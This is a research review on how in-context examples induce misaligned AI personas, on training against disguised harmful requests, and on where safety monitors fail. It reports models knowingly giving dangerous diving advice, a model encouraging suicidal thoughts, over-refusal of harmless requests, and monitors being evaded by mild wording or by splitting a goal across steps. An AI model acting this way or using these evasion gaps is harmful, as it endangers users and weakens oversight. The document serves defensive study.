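Examples that openly show bad behaviour should be stronger evidence for a harmful character than a list of favourite composers. Afonin and colleagues tested such examples on eleven models from four families. They asked 48 open-ended questions and left out any on the subject of the examples, so that copied bad advice about diving, for instance, wouldn't count. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent and had an alignment score below 30. Without examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers.

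Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 21% after 16 examples of harmful advice and 24% after 16 common misconceptions. Both are well below the 80% that Kim and colleagues report for the most affected combination of model and character. But the studies used different models, questions and definitions of harm, so the gap doesn't show that harmless facts are more dangerous than harmful advice.

Larger models weren't safer than smaller ones. In nine comparisons between two models of the same family, the larger model gave clearly more misaligned answers in five and clearly fewer in one. Models that reasoned before answering did no better.

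Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers much less often when some of the examples were true. The rate was 24.2% when all the examples were false, 7.9% when three quarters were, and 1.6% when half were. This is roughly what a model should do if it weighs the examples as evidence, since even one true answer counts strongly against the theory that the speaker is always wrong. The result also suggests that a mixed collection of retrieved documents is less dangerous than a prompt in which all the examples fit the same pattern.

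In an earlier experiment, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 256 examples of insecure code in its prompt. Its answers to other questions didn't become misaligned, although fine-tuning on such code did make models misaligned. Afonin and colleagues got the same result with 64 code examples on two Gemini and two Qwen models. They think this is because the examples were code, while the test questions call for ordinary prose. Qwen3 Max, for instance, replied to a message about a hangover with a computer program.

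That explanation is plausible, but the null result may instead be due to the choice of examples. Insecure code fits a careless programmer at least as well as a malicious one, so it is weaker evidence of a harmful character than advice to ignore an allergic reaction. Either way, the result doesn't show that models are immune to harmful examples in general.

The misconceptions may have suggested a rule rather than a character. The simplest rule that fits them is to give a wrong answer, and a wrong answer to a question about safety is often dangerous. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it had to continue a pattern of incorrect responses, and then told a novice diver that nothing bad would happen.

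Afonin and colleagues found that 16 conspiracy theories led Gemini 3 Pro to give misaligned answers 32.6% of the time, while 16 logical falsehoods, such as the claim that not all positive numbers are positive, did so only 3.1% of the time. If the model had learned only to answer wrongly, both sets should have worked about equally well. The difference may arise because only the conspiracy theories sound like a particular sort of person. The comparison isn't decisive, because the logical falsehoods may also have suggested a narrower rule, such as denying anything that is true by definition.

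Afonin and colleagues think the misaligned answers arise because training teaches a model both to answer safely and to follow the pattern in the prompt, and here the two conflict. To test this, they used the misconceptions again and added an instruction to prioritize either safety or the context. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | No instruction | Safety first | Context first |
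|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2 | 1.2 | 41.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4 | 0.0 | 15.1 |

The results mostly match the prediction, except that Grok 4 didn't get worse when told to follow the context. They are only moderate evidence for a conflict, because almost any theory predicts that a model will give safer answers when told to put safety first. They do show that the examples hadn't removed Gemini's ability to tell safe advice from dangerous advice, since one short instruction restored most of its safe behaviour.

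The models' written reasoning supports this. Of 264 traces sampled from misaligned answers, 67% contained words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". Many of these models seem to have recognised the danger and continued the pattern anyway. Li and Harris found similar cases of recognition without refusal inside a different model.

### Is the model only playing a part?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still find them unremarkable, because a prompt full of first-person facts about Hitler looks like a request to impersonate him. On this view, the model recognises Hitler, infers that the user wants an impersonation, and provides one. Its own conduct would be unchanged, like that of an actor playing a part.

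There is good evidence for part of this. Given a series of such facts, Llama 3.3 70B has sometimes generated comments that the user seemed to be building a profile of one person. Researchers who study the effect also accept that when a model adopts a character through the prompt, it is largely role-playing. But a model can change its behavior while role-playing, so role-play and behavior change need separate tests.

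In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues score adoption depth and value drift separately, each from 0 to 1. Adoption depth covers whether the model claims the character's identity, denies being an AI and stays in character when asked to step out of it. Value drift mainly covers whether the model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests and gives more misaligned answers to open questions. The table shows the results of turning GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in different ways.

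| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 facts in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with only the name | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with the name and an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

After 32 facts, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort, but its behavior hardly changed. It refused when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, while the fine-tuned version and the one with the full system prompt both gave advice. For all the characters and models they tried, Berczi and colleagues classify the persona produced by plain facts as surface role-play that ends when the user asks for the AI.

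The last two rows suggest why the facts had so little effect on conduct. The name alone produced deep adoption but modest drift, and the drift more than tripled when the system prompt also told the model to answer in character. For GPT-4.1, then, much of the harmful conduct comes from following an explicit instruction to answer in character, which a list of facts doesn't contain.

These results are fairly robust for this one character. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same adoption scores and put the drift from 32 facts at 0.12. But most other combinations of model and character have only eight samples per question. The wording of the questions also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which the fine-tuned Voldemort defended impossible claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55.

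The small drift in GPT-4.1 doesn't contradict the high rates that Kim and colleagues report, since GPT-4.1 was also much more resistant than Llama in the group's earlier experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 was even more resistant. The facts had little effect on it, and a system prompt gave it an adoption depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. It rarely refused questions about its identity and kept answering as the Assistant. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character and safety training is responsible. If they are right, developers can make a model much more resistant, but the experiment compares finished models and can't show which part of the training had this effect.

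In their tests, a model's values never drifted unless the model also took on the identity. If this held generally, developers could look for harmful personas by asking a model who it is. But the researchers designed almost all of these tests to produce a character they had chosen. Afonin and colleagues found misaligned answers in models whose prompts described no character, and those models had no new name to report.

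### Does the model believe its lines?

Challenging the model is another way to distinguish acting from a deeper change. Sturgeon and colleagues presented an outdated belief as something the model had said, such as the claim that light waves travel through an invisible ether. They then told the model that many experts disagree and asked whether it was sure. They also asked follow-up questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

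They compared three kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B. The first used 300 answers in a historical character's voice. The second, Open Character Training, used preference optimisation to teach the model the voice and worldview in a written description of the character, then trained it on self-descriptions in character. The third used bad medical advice and produced a generally misaligned model. The table also shows how far the truth probe moved, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

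| Fine-tuning | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because its false claims concerned subjects such as historical atrocities and the rights of humans over AI. But the difference from the first row is large, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that it remained when they gave both kinds of model the same amount of training. The model trained on answers in character often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, so it hadn't simply stopped playing the character under pressure.

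Sturgeon and colleagues class facts in the prompt, system prompts and simple fine-tuning as shallow methods, which change what the model says much more than what it represents as true. This supports doubts about whether the model believes what it says, and it is a reason not to equate a persona produced by harmless facts with emergent misalignment from harmful training.

However, the test covers only the model's beliefs about facts, and harmful conduct depends at least as much on values and aims. A swindler, for example, knows that his claims are false. A model could therefore become willing to deceive its user without the probe showing any change in those beliefs.

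### Views, advice and actions

Most of the evidence about harmless facts concerns views stated in models' answers, such as what they would do as rulers of the world or what they thought about other people. Berczi and colleagues came closest to testing conduct by including requests for harmful help, and the facts had little effect on GPT-4.1's answers. None of these studies gave a model tools and harmless facts about a villain, then checked whether it would delete a file, move money or mislead a colleague. An agent might give alarming answers in character and still do its work normally, or it might give ordinary answers and act harmfully.

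A change of persona can affect how a model treats its user. Lu and colleagues took models' activity as the default Assistant and subtracted their average activity across hundreds of other roles. The difference is a direction that measures how close a model is to the Assistant persona. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the Assistant along this direction and ended up encouraging thoughts of suicide. It gave fewer harmful answers when the researchers kept its activity within the normal range, so the movement was probably a cause of the harm. But that conversation contained emotional disclosures, and a list of facts may move a model differently.

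Bad advice is harder for a sceptic to dismiss than opinions about world domination, because a user may act on it. In tests by Afonin and colleagues, a user with borrowed scuba equipment and no training asked what could go wrong on an ocean dive the next day. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a safety warning would break the pattern of wrong answers, and it gave no warning. Another time, it put safety first in its reasoning and listed burst lungs, gas bubbles in the blood and drowning as dangers.

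## Can training teach a model to judge purpose rather than wording?

Gemini's answers to the diving question suggest that the model already knew enough to answer safely but did not use that knowledge reliably. Several recent training methods try to fix this by taking the answer a model gives under good conditions, such as when the harm is obvious or a safety policy is provided, and training the model to give the same answer without that help.

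### Answering a disguised request like a plain one

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts. One is a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. The other is the same request wrapped in extra text, such as a fictional setting, which leads the model to answer. Training makes the model respond to the wrapped request as it does to the plain one. The model's own refusal is the target, so nobody has to write an ideal answer.

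*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model to treat a request wrapped in extra text like the plain request. The first uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer the wrapped request as it answers the plain one. The second trains the model's hidden states on the wrapped prompt to match those on the plain prompt, over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

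Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the share of wrapped harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two benchmarks, the model answered 5.7% of them after SFT and 38.1% when trained on hidden states instead. But the SFT version answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 88.3% for the version trained on hidden states. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would lead the SFT version to answer more of them.

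Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that SFT leads models to memorise the surface of the training answers. Their alternative, from May 2026, works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that learns.
2. Give the student the wrapped request and let it write its own answer.
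3. Give the teacher the plain request followed by the student's answer, and compute the probability it assigns to each token of that answer.
4. Adjust the student to reduce the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's.

For each token, the gap is

δ = log(student's probability, given the wrapped request) − log(teacher's probability, given the plain request)

Suppose the student begins its answer with "Sure", to which it assigns a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.006. Then δ is log 100, or about 4.6, and training makes the student much less likely to begin that way. "On-policy" means the student learns from answers it currently writes, including its mistakes, rather than from a fixed set of good answers.

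The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests and their wrapped versions, then tested them on other requests. On a fixed set of wrapped requests, both methods cut harmful answers from 32–38% to at most about 4%. In a harder test, another model learned to rewrite each request, making up to 40 attempts until the defended model complied. The table shows the percentage of requests for which this attack succeeded and the scores on three tests of general ability.

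| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Science | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | SFT | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | On-policy | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | SFT | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | On-policy | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
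| | SFT | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | On-policy | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

On-policy training made the models very hard to trick, even for an attacker that adapted to them. The claim of minimal degradation understates the loss for Qwen3-8B, which dropped about 19 points in science and 22 in maths. gpt-oss-20b had a perfect safety score after SFT, but this means little because the model could barely do other tasks.

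### When there is no plain request

A disguised request is still harmful when the disguise is removed, but in a case of implied harm, the query is harmless without the demonstrations.

Training a model to answer as if the examples weren't there may be enough to keep it from adopting a villain's persona. Without the facts about the villain, the model answers an innocent question as the ordinary Assistant, and it could learn to keep doing so when the facts are present. It might then also ignore facts about a harmless character whom the user wants it to play. This training wouldn't work for a latent task, which the model has to infer from the demonstrations. It can't tell from "Egypt" alone that it should name the capital, so if it learned to ignore the demonstrations, it would lose in-context learning.

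Consistency training teaches a model that the text around a request shouldn't matter, but when harm is only implied, that text contains all the evidence. Some of the wrapped prompts that Irpan and colleagues used hid a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones. These prompts resemble a set of harmless demonstrations, but they still state the harmful request, so the model can learn to find it and ignore the rest.

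Developers could instead write out the latent task as a plain request for the teacher and show the student only the demonstrations. Another experiment by Han and colleagues has roughly this form. The teacher's prompt contained a safety fact, for example that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The student saw only a parent's request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes. The researchers trained on 5,616 such prompts and tested on subjects absent from the training data. On-policy training was better than SFT at getting two of the three models to raise the relevant hazard, and about as good for the third.

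A model can therefore learn to supply a warning that nobody put in its prompt. But the question included the child's age and the tomatoes, and the 104 safety facts came from published guidance. To train a model to recognize implied harm, developers would have to think of harmful latent tasks in advance and write harmless examples of each. The teacher would also have to refuse each task when it was stated explicitly, because the method adds no new knowledge, as Han and colleagues point out. Neither they nor Irpan and colleagues tested harmless demonstrations.

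### Reasoning over a written policy

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, also gives the teacher something the student doesn't see, a written safety policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the procedure. Each training prompt has a label for its category of harm. The teacher, a reasoning model, receives the prompt with the policies for that category and writes out its reasoning and an answer. SFT then trains the student to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so it has to recall the policy. Guan and colleagues used one model in both roles, while later researchers often used a stronger model to teach a weaker one.

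This could help with implied harm because a policy can define harm by purpose, and the model can use its reasoning to work out what a set of examples is for. In tests by Wen and colleagues, a policy in the prompt helped GPT-5.1 notice hidden hazards, but the researchers had chosen the policy to fit the kind of harm, just as the labels select the policy in training. A deployed model has to find the relevant policy unaided, and harmless demonstrations may contain no words that point to it.

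The reasoning may also never mention the harmful task, since models can apply a hidden rule better than they can state it. Liu, Wan and Liu largely closed that gap in a small model by training it, which suggests that developers could include practice at stating the shared rule in safety training. The model would still have to act on its conclusion, and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes gave a dangerous answer even after recognising a danger in its reasoning.

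Laboratories now combine written rules, reasoning and safety training, but they don't always explain how these fit together. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's public framework for how its models should behave. Since at least GPT-5, OpenAI has also trained its reasoning models to think before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request, and it refuses fewer harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests with disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%.

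The claim about context is the most relevant here, but the overview gives no figures for it. The overview also credits new training techniques but doesn't say whether policy reasoning is one of them. "Context" could mean a user's earlier messages, as in the case of the man looking for his former wife. A model might handle those well but still miss a purpose that only a set of examples conveys.

### Stating the goal and the consequences

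Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, move safety training earlier, between pretraining and SFT, and mix it with ordinary problems. They reason that refusing well and solving a problem well require the same steps. For instance, a model that knows how account recovery works can use that knowledge to help someone who has forgotten a password, or to recognise a request that would let a stranger into someone else's account.

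The researchers started with about 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary. For each one, whether a maths problem or an attempt to steal a password, the base model wrote a short document with the same seven fields: the task, the core goal, relevant knowledge, key constraints, possible consequences, the best feasible path and a check of the facts. It then wrote out its reasoning and an answer based on the document. Another model judged the results, and the researchers trained the base model on those that passed, about 200 million tokens in total.

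After mid-training and before any SFT, the share of harmful requests that three Qwen3 models answered fell from 25–34% to 5–8%, and their general ability improved. Much of the safety remained after later training. After SFT on ordinary data alone, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 7.6% of harmful requests, while a version without mid-training answered 13.6%. After reinforcement learning on ordinary data alone, its safety was 1.4 points lower than after reinforcement learning that included safety data. Without mid-training, the difference was 13.2 points.

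The 4-billion-parameter model answered 22.8% of harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues used the reasoning as SFT data, and 7.5% when they used it in mid-training. Safety and general ability both got worse when they removed the goal, the knowledge or the consequences from the form. This is some evidence that stating a request's goal helps, though a model could learn to fill in the goal correctly and still refuse because of the wording.

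The model also wrote its training material with access to a reference answer and a label marking the prompt as safe or unsafe, so it was explaining a verdict it already had. After training, it has to reach the verdict from the prompt alone. A person can label a single request by reading it, but a set of harmless demonstrations has to be labeled as a whole, by someone who has noticed what task they convey together. The tests covered direct and disguised harmful requests, but none used harmless demonstrations.

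### Demonstrations that carry a protective rule

If a model can infer a harmful task from examples, it should also be able to infer a protective one. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what such examples should contain. They noticed that a typical refusal combines a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason.

Each base model's prompt contained five examples, three with ordinary requests and two with harmful ones. Depending on the condition, the replies to the harmful requests gave a stock refusal, a reason, or both. In every condition, the models answered at most 6% of new harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that sound alarming that they answered on two benchmarks, XSTest and OKTest.

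| Replies to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | Mistral-7B, XSTest | Mistral-7B, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 58 | 65 | 52 | 53 |
| Reason only | 81 | 84 | 72 | 68 |
| Both | 52 | 65 | 49 | 48 |

The models answered many more harmless requests after two examples with reasons than after two with stock refusals. Safety fell slightly on one set of harmful requests, where Llama answered 6% after examples with reasons alone and 1–3% in the other conditions.

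The theory of latent tasks offers a plausible explanation. A stock refusal of a harmful request fits the rule "refuse alarming words" about as well as the rule "refuse harmful purposes", but a reason that names the harm fits the second rule much better. Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. Llama answered 39% of the XSTest requests after training on refusals with reasons, 71% after training on reasons alone, and 80% when each reason named the specific action and its danger.

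In another fine-tuning experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal to a reply only when the request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as ones about photography. Models trained with other words answered 88–90% of the same questions. Training on the stock sentence seems to teach a model to associate refusal with whatever words appear in the requests, which fits the earlier evidence on refusal triggers.

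The experiment that put safety examples in the prompt had no condition without them, so it can't show how much protection they added. Its harmful requests were also stated openly rather than implied. A demonstration that teaches a model to recognize implied harm would probably have to include a whole set of harmless examples and a reply that explains their purpose. It would be long, and it might teach the model to distrust sets of examples in general.

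### Harmless analogies and role-play

A model trained to detect hidden harmful purposes will sometimes mistake a harmless prompt for a harmful one. A teacher may give a model facts about a dictator so that pupils can interview him as a character. A novelist may want a convincing con man, and an engineer may explain a computer virus by comparing it to an infection. A harmful prompt could contain the same examples in the same arrangement.

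Innocent prompts are also far more common. Suppose that one in 1,000 prompts of this kind has a harmful purpose, and that a model refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would refuse, on average, about 20 innocent ones and 0.9 harmful ones. If one prompt in ten were harmful, the same model would refuse 18 innocent prompts and 90 harmful ones. So it makes sense for a model to refuse more readily where harm is more likely. OpenAI does something like this with Astra, which it trained to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

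Consistency training has a particular problem with fiction, because the fictional setting in its training pairs is always a disguise. In one example from Han and colleagues, the trained model refuses to write a film scene in which a con man tries to trick his victim. The refusal counts as a success on the benchmark, and the request may well have been a trick. But a screenwriter could have made the same request with the actual purpose of making a film.

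A model can respond safely without refusing. If it suspects it is taking on a villain's persona, it can answer the question as the Assistant, and if it notices a hazard, it can help and add a warning. In the cherry tomato example, the teacher's prompt called for help with a warning and ruled out refusal. The trained student still refused to give the recipe, when it could have suggested cutting up the tomatoes. After on-policy training, Llama-3.1-8B's score on harmless questions about the same subjects fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The researchers attribute the drop to over-refusal on a few of the facts.

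The side effects of this training also depend on the mix of prompts. When Zhao and colleagues used only harmful prompts for mid-training, their model stopped answering harmful requests altogether, but it refused far more harmless ones and its general ability dropped. A mix with 25% harmful prompts gave the best balance between safety and usefulness.

A model that judges purpose better should also refuse fewer harmless requests that contain alarming words. Most tests of over-refusal use such requests, so the model could do very well on them and still refuse the teacher and the novelist, whose wording is mild. Developers who relied on these tests would miss the new mistakes.

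### Why a test needs harmless prompts in the same format

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show how badly a refusal rate can mislead when a test includes only harmful prompts. They gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They presented each request first as plain text and then in an encoded format, with unusual look-alike characters and a template that announced the encoding. Their measure of success is the harm gap:

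harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A model that refuses everything or nothing has a harm gap of zero. The table gives refusal rates in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
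| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

Under the encoding, Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals are not evidence that it recognized harm. It looks like the safest of the four models only when harmful requests are considered alone. By that same measure Mistral appears to become much safer under the encoding, but its harm gap shrank a little.

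To find out what caused Llama's refusals, the researchers kept the template but restored ordinary letters. Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests, so the template alone was enough to cause most of the refusals. A model trained to be wary of demonstrations could similarly refuse any prompt that looks like a list of examples.

Testing only harmful prompts can also miss progress. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Its refusal rate on encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while the harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points. In plain text, refusals of harmless requests fell from 45% to 17% at the DPO stage, which is also when ordinary helpful examples stopped weakening refusal in OLMo.

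For implied harm, the comparison prompts would have to match the harmful ones in everything but purpose. The harmless characters that Kim, Berczi and Ududec used would work well. A test could give a model ten facts about either a tyrant or a composer, ask the same questions in each case, and count refusals and misaligned answers. For latent tasks, the test could pair each harmful set of demonstrations with a harmless set of the same length and layout. If training raised refusals equally for harmful and harmless prompts, the model would have learned to distrust lists of examples regardless of their purpose.

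## Can a monitor see a purpose that no single example states?

Developers can use a monitor, as well as the model itself, to recognise a harmful purpose. What the monitor can catch depends first on what it reads. The table shows the best each kind of monitor could do.

| What the monitor reads | Stated harm | Shown harm | Implied harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message at a time | Yes | Yes, if it also checks the demonstrations | Not without blocking innocent prompts too |
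| The whole conversation | Yes | Yes | Only if it works out what the examples jointly suggest |
| The answer alone | If the answer is openly harmful | If the answer is openly harmful | Often not, because the answer may look harmless too |
| The model's internal activity | Yes | Yes | Only if the model represents the purpose as harmful |

Real monitors do worse than this, even on single requests.

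### Harmful requests in mild words

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks. The indirect version only implies the purpose, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening it. Two language models checked that the purpose stayed the same across versions, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

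Karne sampled eight answers to each version from Gemma-4-31B and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a milder one. For 86% of these, two graders both found at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request, so the milder wording usually hadn't made the request harmless.

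Karne then tested four classifiers that read only the request and three monitors that read Gemma's hidden states. Each used a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests each one flagged. The last two columns group the indirect requests by how Gemma responded.

| Monitor | Blunt | Indirect | Indirect, refused by Gemma | Indirect, answered by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
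| Llama Guard 3 | 94 | 15 | 26 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99 | 40 | 55 | 26 |
| WildGuard | 99 | 54 | 63 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76 | 59 | 63 | 55 |
| Linear probe | 94 | 43 | 67 | 21 |
| Attention probe | 99 | 45 | 71 | 22 |
| Latent Guard | 87 | 44 | 66 | 24 |

A monitor adds protection only on requests that the model would otherwise answer, and every monitor did worst on those. The gap is small for gpt-oss-safeguard in this table, but among the direct requests, it flagged 78% of the ones Gemma refused and 39% of the ones Gemma answered.

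Combining monitors barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in milder wording, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153, and all seven monitors together missed 184 with the combined false-alarm rate held at 1%.

An experiment on Qwen3Guard suggests why. Karne measured how the classifier's hidden states change, on average, when an indirect request is reworded bluntly. Adding half of this change to the hidden states for indirect requests that Gemma had answered raised the share Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 91%, with the text unchanged. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, while the change measured on harmless requests raised the share to 70%. The classifier thus seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm, which is the wording hypothesis applied to a monitor.

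This is partly reasonable. Karne knows that the purpose is the same because each set of three comes from one harmful request, but a monitor has only the text, and innocent people probably ask the indirect version more often. This justification is strongest when the harm depends on who is asking, as with the man looking for his former wife, and weaker when the answer would be dangerous no matter who received it.

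### Training a monitor to ignore the wording

Karne also fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest. The table shows the percentage of requests flagged, again with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The first column covers indirect harmful requests that Gemma answered. The next two show false alarms on harmless requests with indirect wording and on XSTest requests, which sound alarming but are harmless.

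| Training data | Harmful requests caught | False alarms, indirect | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 |

(All the training sets also included harmless prompts.)

When only the harmful examples included indirect wording, the classifier learned to flag indirect wording itself. Including it in both the harmful and harmless examples mostly fixed this. Karne then tried a common remedy for false alarms, adding harmless requests that look harmful. When he added these to the harmful requests in their original wording, the classifier caught only 3.5% of the indirect harmful requests. The added requests were mostly indirect and all labeled "safe", so the classifier had apparently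 learned that indirect requests are safe.

The same thing could easily happen with implied harm. If every list of biographical facts in a monitor's training data pointed to a tyrant, the monitor would learn to flag biographies. The training data would also need matching lists about composers and nurses, labelled as safe.

Karne's indirect requests are still easier to detect than implied harm, because each request contains evidence of the aim. A monitor that misses a harmful aim in one mildly worded sentence is unlikely to detect an aim spread over twenty.

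### Writing the purpose down first

Most safety classifiers label a prompt directly. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained classifiers to write one sentence about what the user wants before giving the label. They selected 1,275 prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier to label, and had people describe the intent behind each one and judge whether it was harmful.

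They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.749 |
| | SFT on intents and labels | 0.792 |
| | DPO against intents that led to a wrong label | 0.812 |
| | DPO against intents that misdescribed the user's goal | 0.809 |
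| | Reinforcement learning, reward for the label | 0.818 |
| | Reinforcement learning, reward for label and intent | 0.836 |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 0.802 |
| | SFT on intents and labels | 0.808 |
| | SFT on a larger model's reasoning, with human intents | 0.822 |

For comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without any special training. The DPO scores come from the best of ten runs, chosen on separate data. The two kinds of DPO averaged 0.795 and 0.786 over all ten runs, so there is little sign that DPO reliably improves on SFT.

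The two reinforcement learning rows give the clearest evidence that intent matters. Both classifiers wrote an intent before the label, but only one was rewarded for matching the human description. The reward added 0.018, a modest gain, and the model takes about 25 milliseconds per prompt. In the third Gemma method, the classifier learned from reasoning written by a larger model. Reasoning that included an intent worked better than reasoning that didn't in nine of the 12 pairings of a larger and a smaller model.

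On one benchmark of real conversations, the SFT classifier sometimes described a prompt's harmless goal correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of a word in it. Reinforcement learning fixed some of these cases. Stating a prompt's purpose and basing the verdict on it are therefore separate skills, and a classifier needs training in both.

The method could in principle extend to implied harm if an annotator described the purpose of a whole set of demonstrations. But Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts, and people found even those difficult to judge, with moderate agreement on harm (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

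### Reading the whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors that read one message with monitors that read everything so far. In 582 of its conversations, a user splits a harmful goal into a series of harmless-looking requests, typically seven, and an agent carries them out. Another 583 conversations are harmless.

The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. In the last two columns, false alarms are limited to 10% of the harmless conversations. The first flag counts as well timed if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal.

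| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Caught (%) | Well timed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78 | 33 |
| Everything so far, for the purpose of the requests together | 0.960 | 96 | 17 |
| Everything so far, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94 | 43 |
| Passages that a first model picks out from everything so far | 0.953 | 93 | 50 |

The first and third monitors both judge the agent's latest action, so the rise from 78% to 94% is a fair measure of what the context adds. But 78% is already high for a monitor that reads only one message. The user's requests look harmless, but the agent's own work often doesn't, such as when it drafts an email to trick someone into giving up a password. If the harm is only implied, there may be no single message that looks harmful.

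The poorly timed flags mostly came too early, often at a harmless preparatory step. Some of them may be good guesses about where the conversation was going. A monitor for implied harm would constantly face this problem, since the evidence builds gradually and early examples fit many innocent purposes. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for ordinary use, where harmful conversations are so rare that nearly all the flags would be false.

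Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. For most models, monitors told to judge the agent's action still flagged 28–48% of these conversations, so they were partly reacting to the user's request.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives each conversation as a whole two labels, one for an attempt to cause or obtain harm and one for harmful material in the text. A refused request for a defamatory message has harmful intent but no harmful content, and a summary of an abusive forum thread can have the reverse. Implied harm would usually be intent without content, and a monitor with a single label for both could easily miss it.

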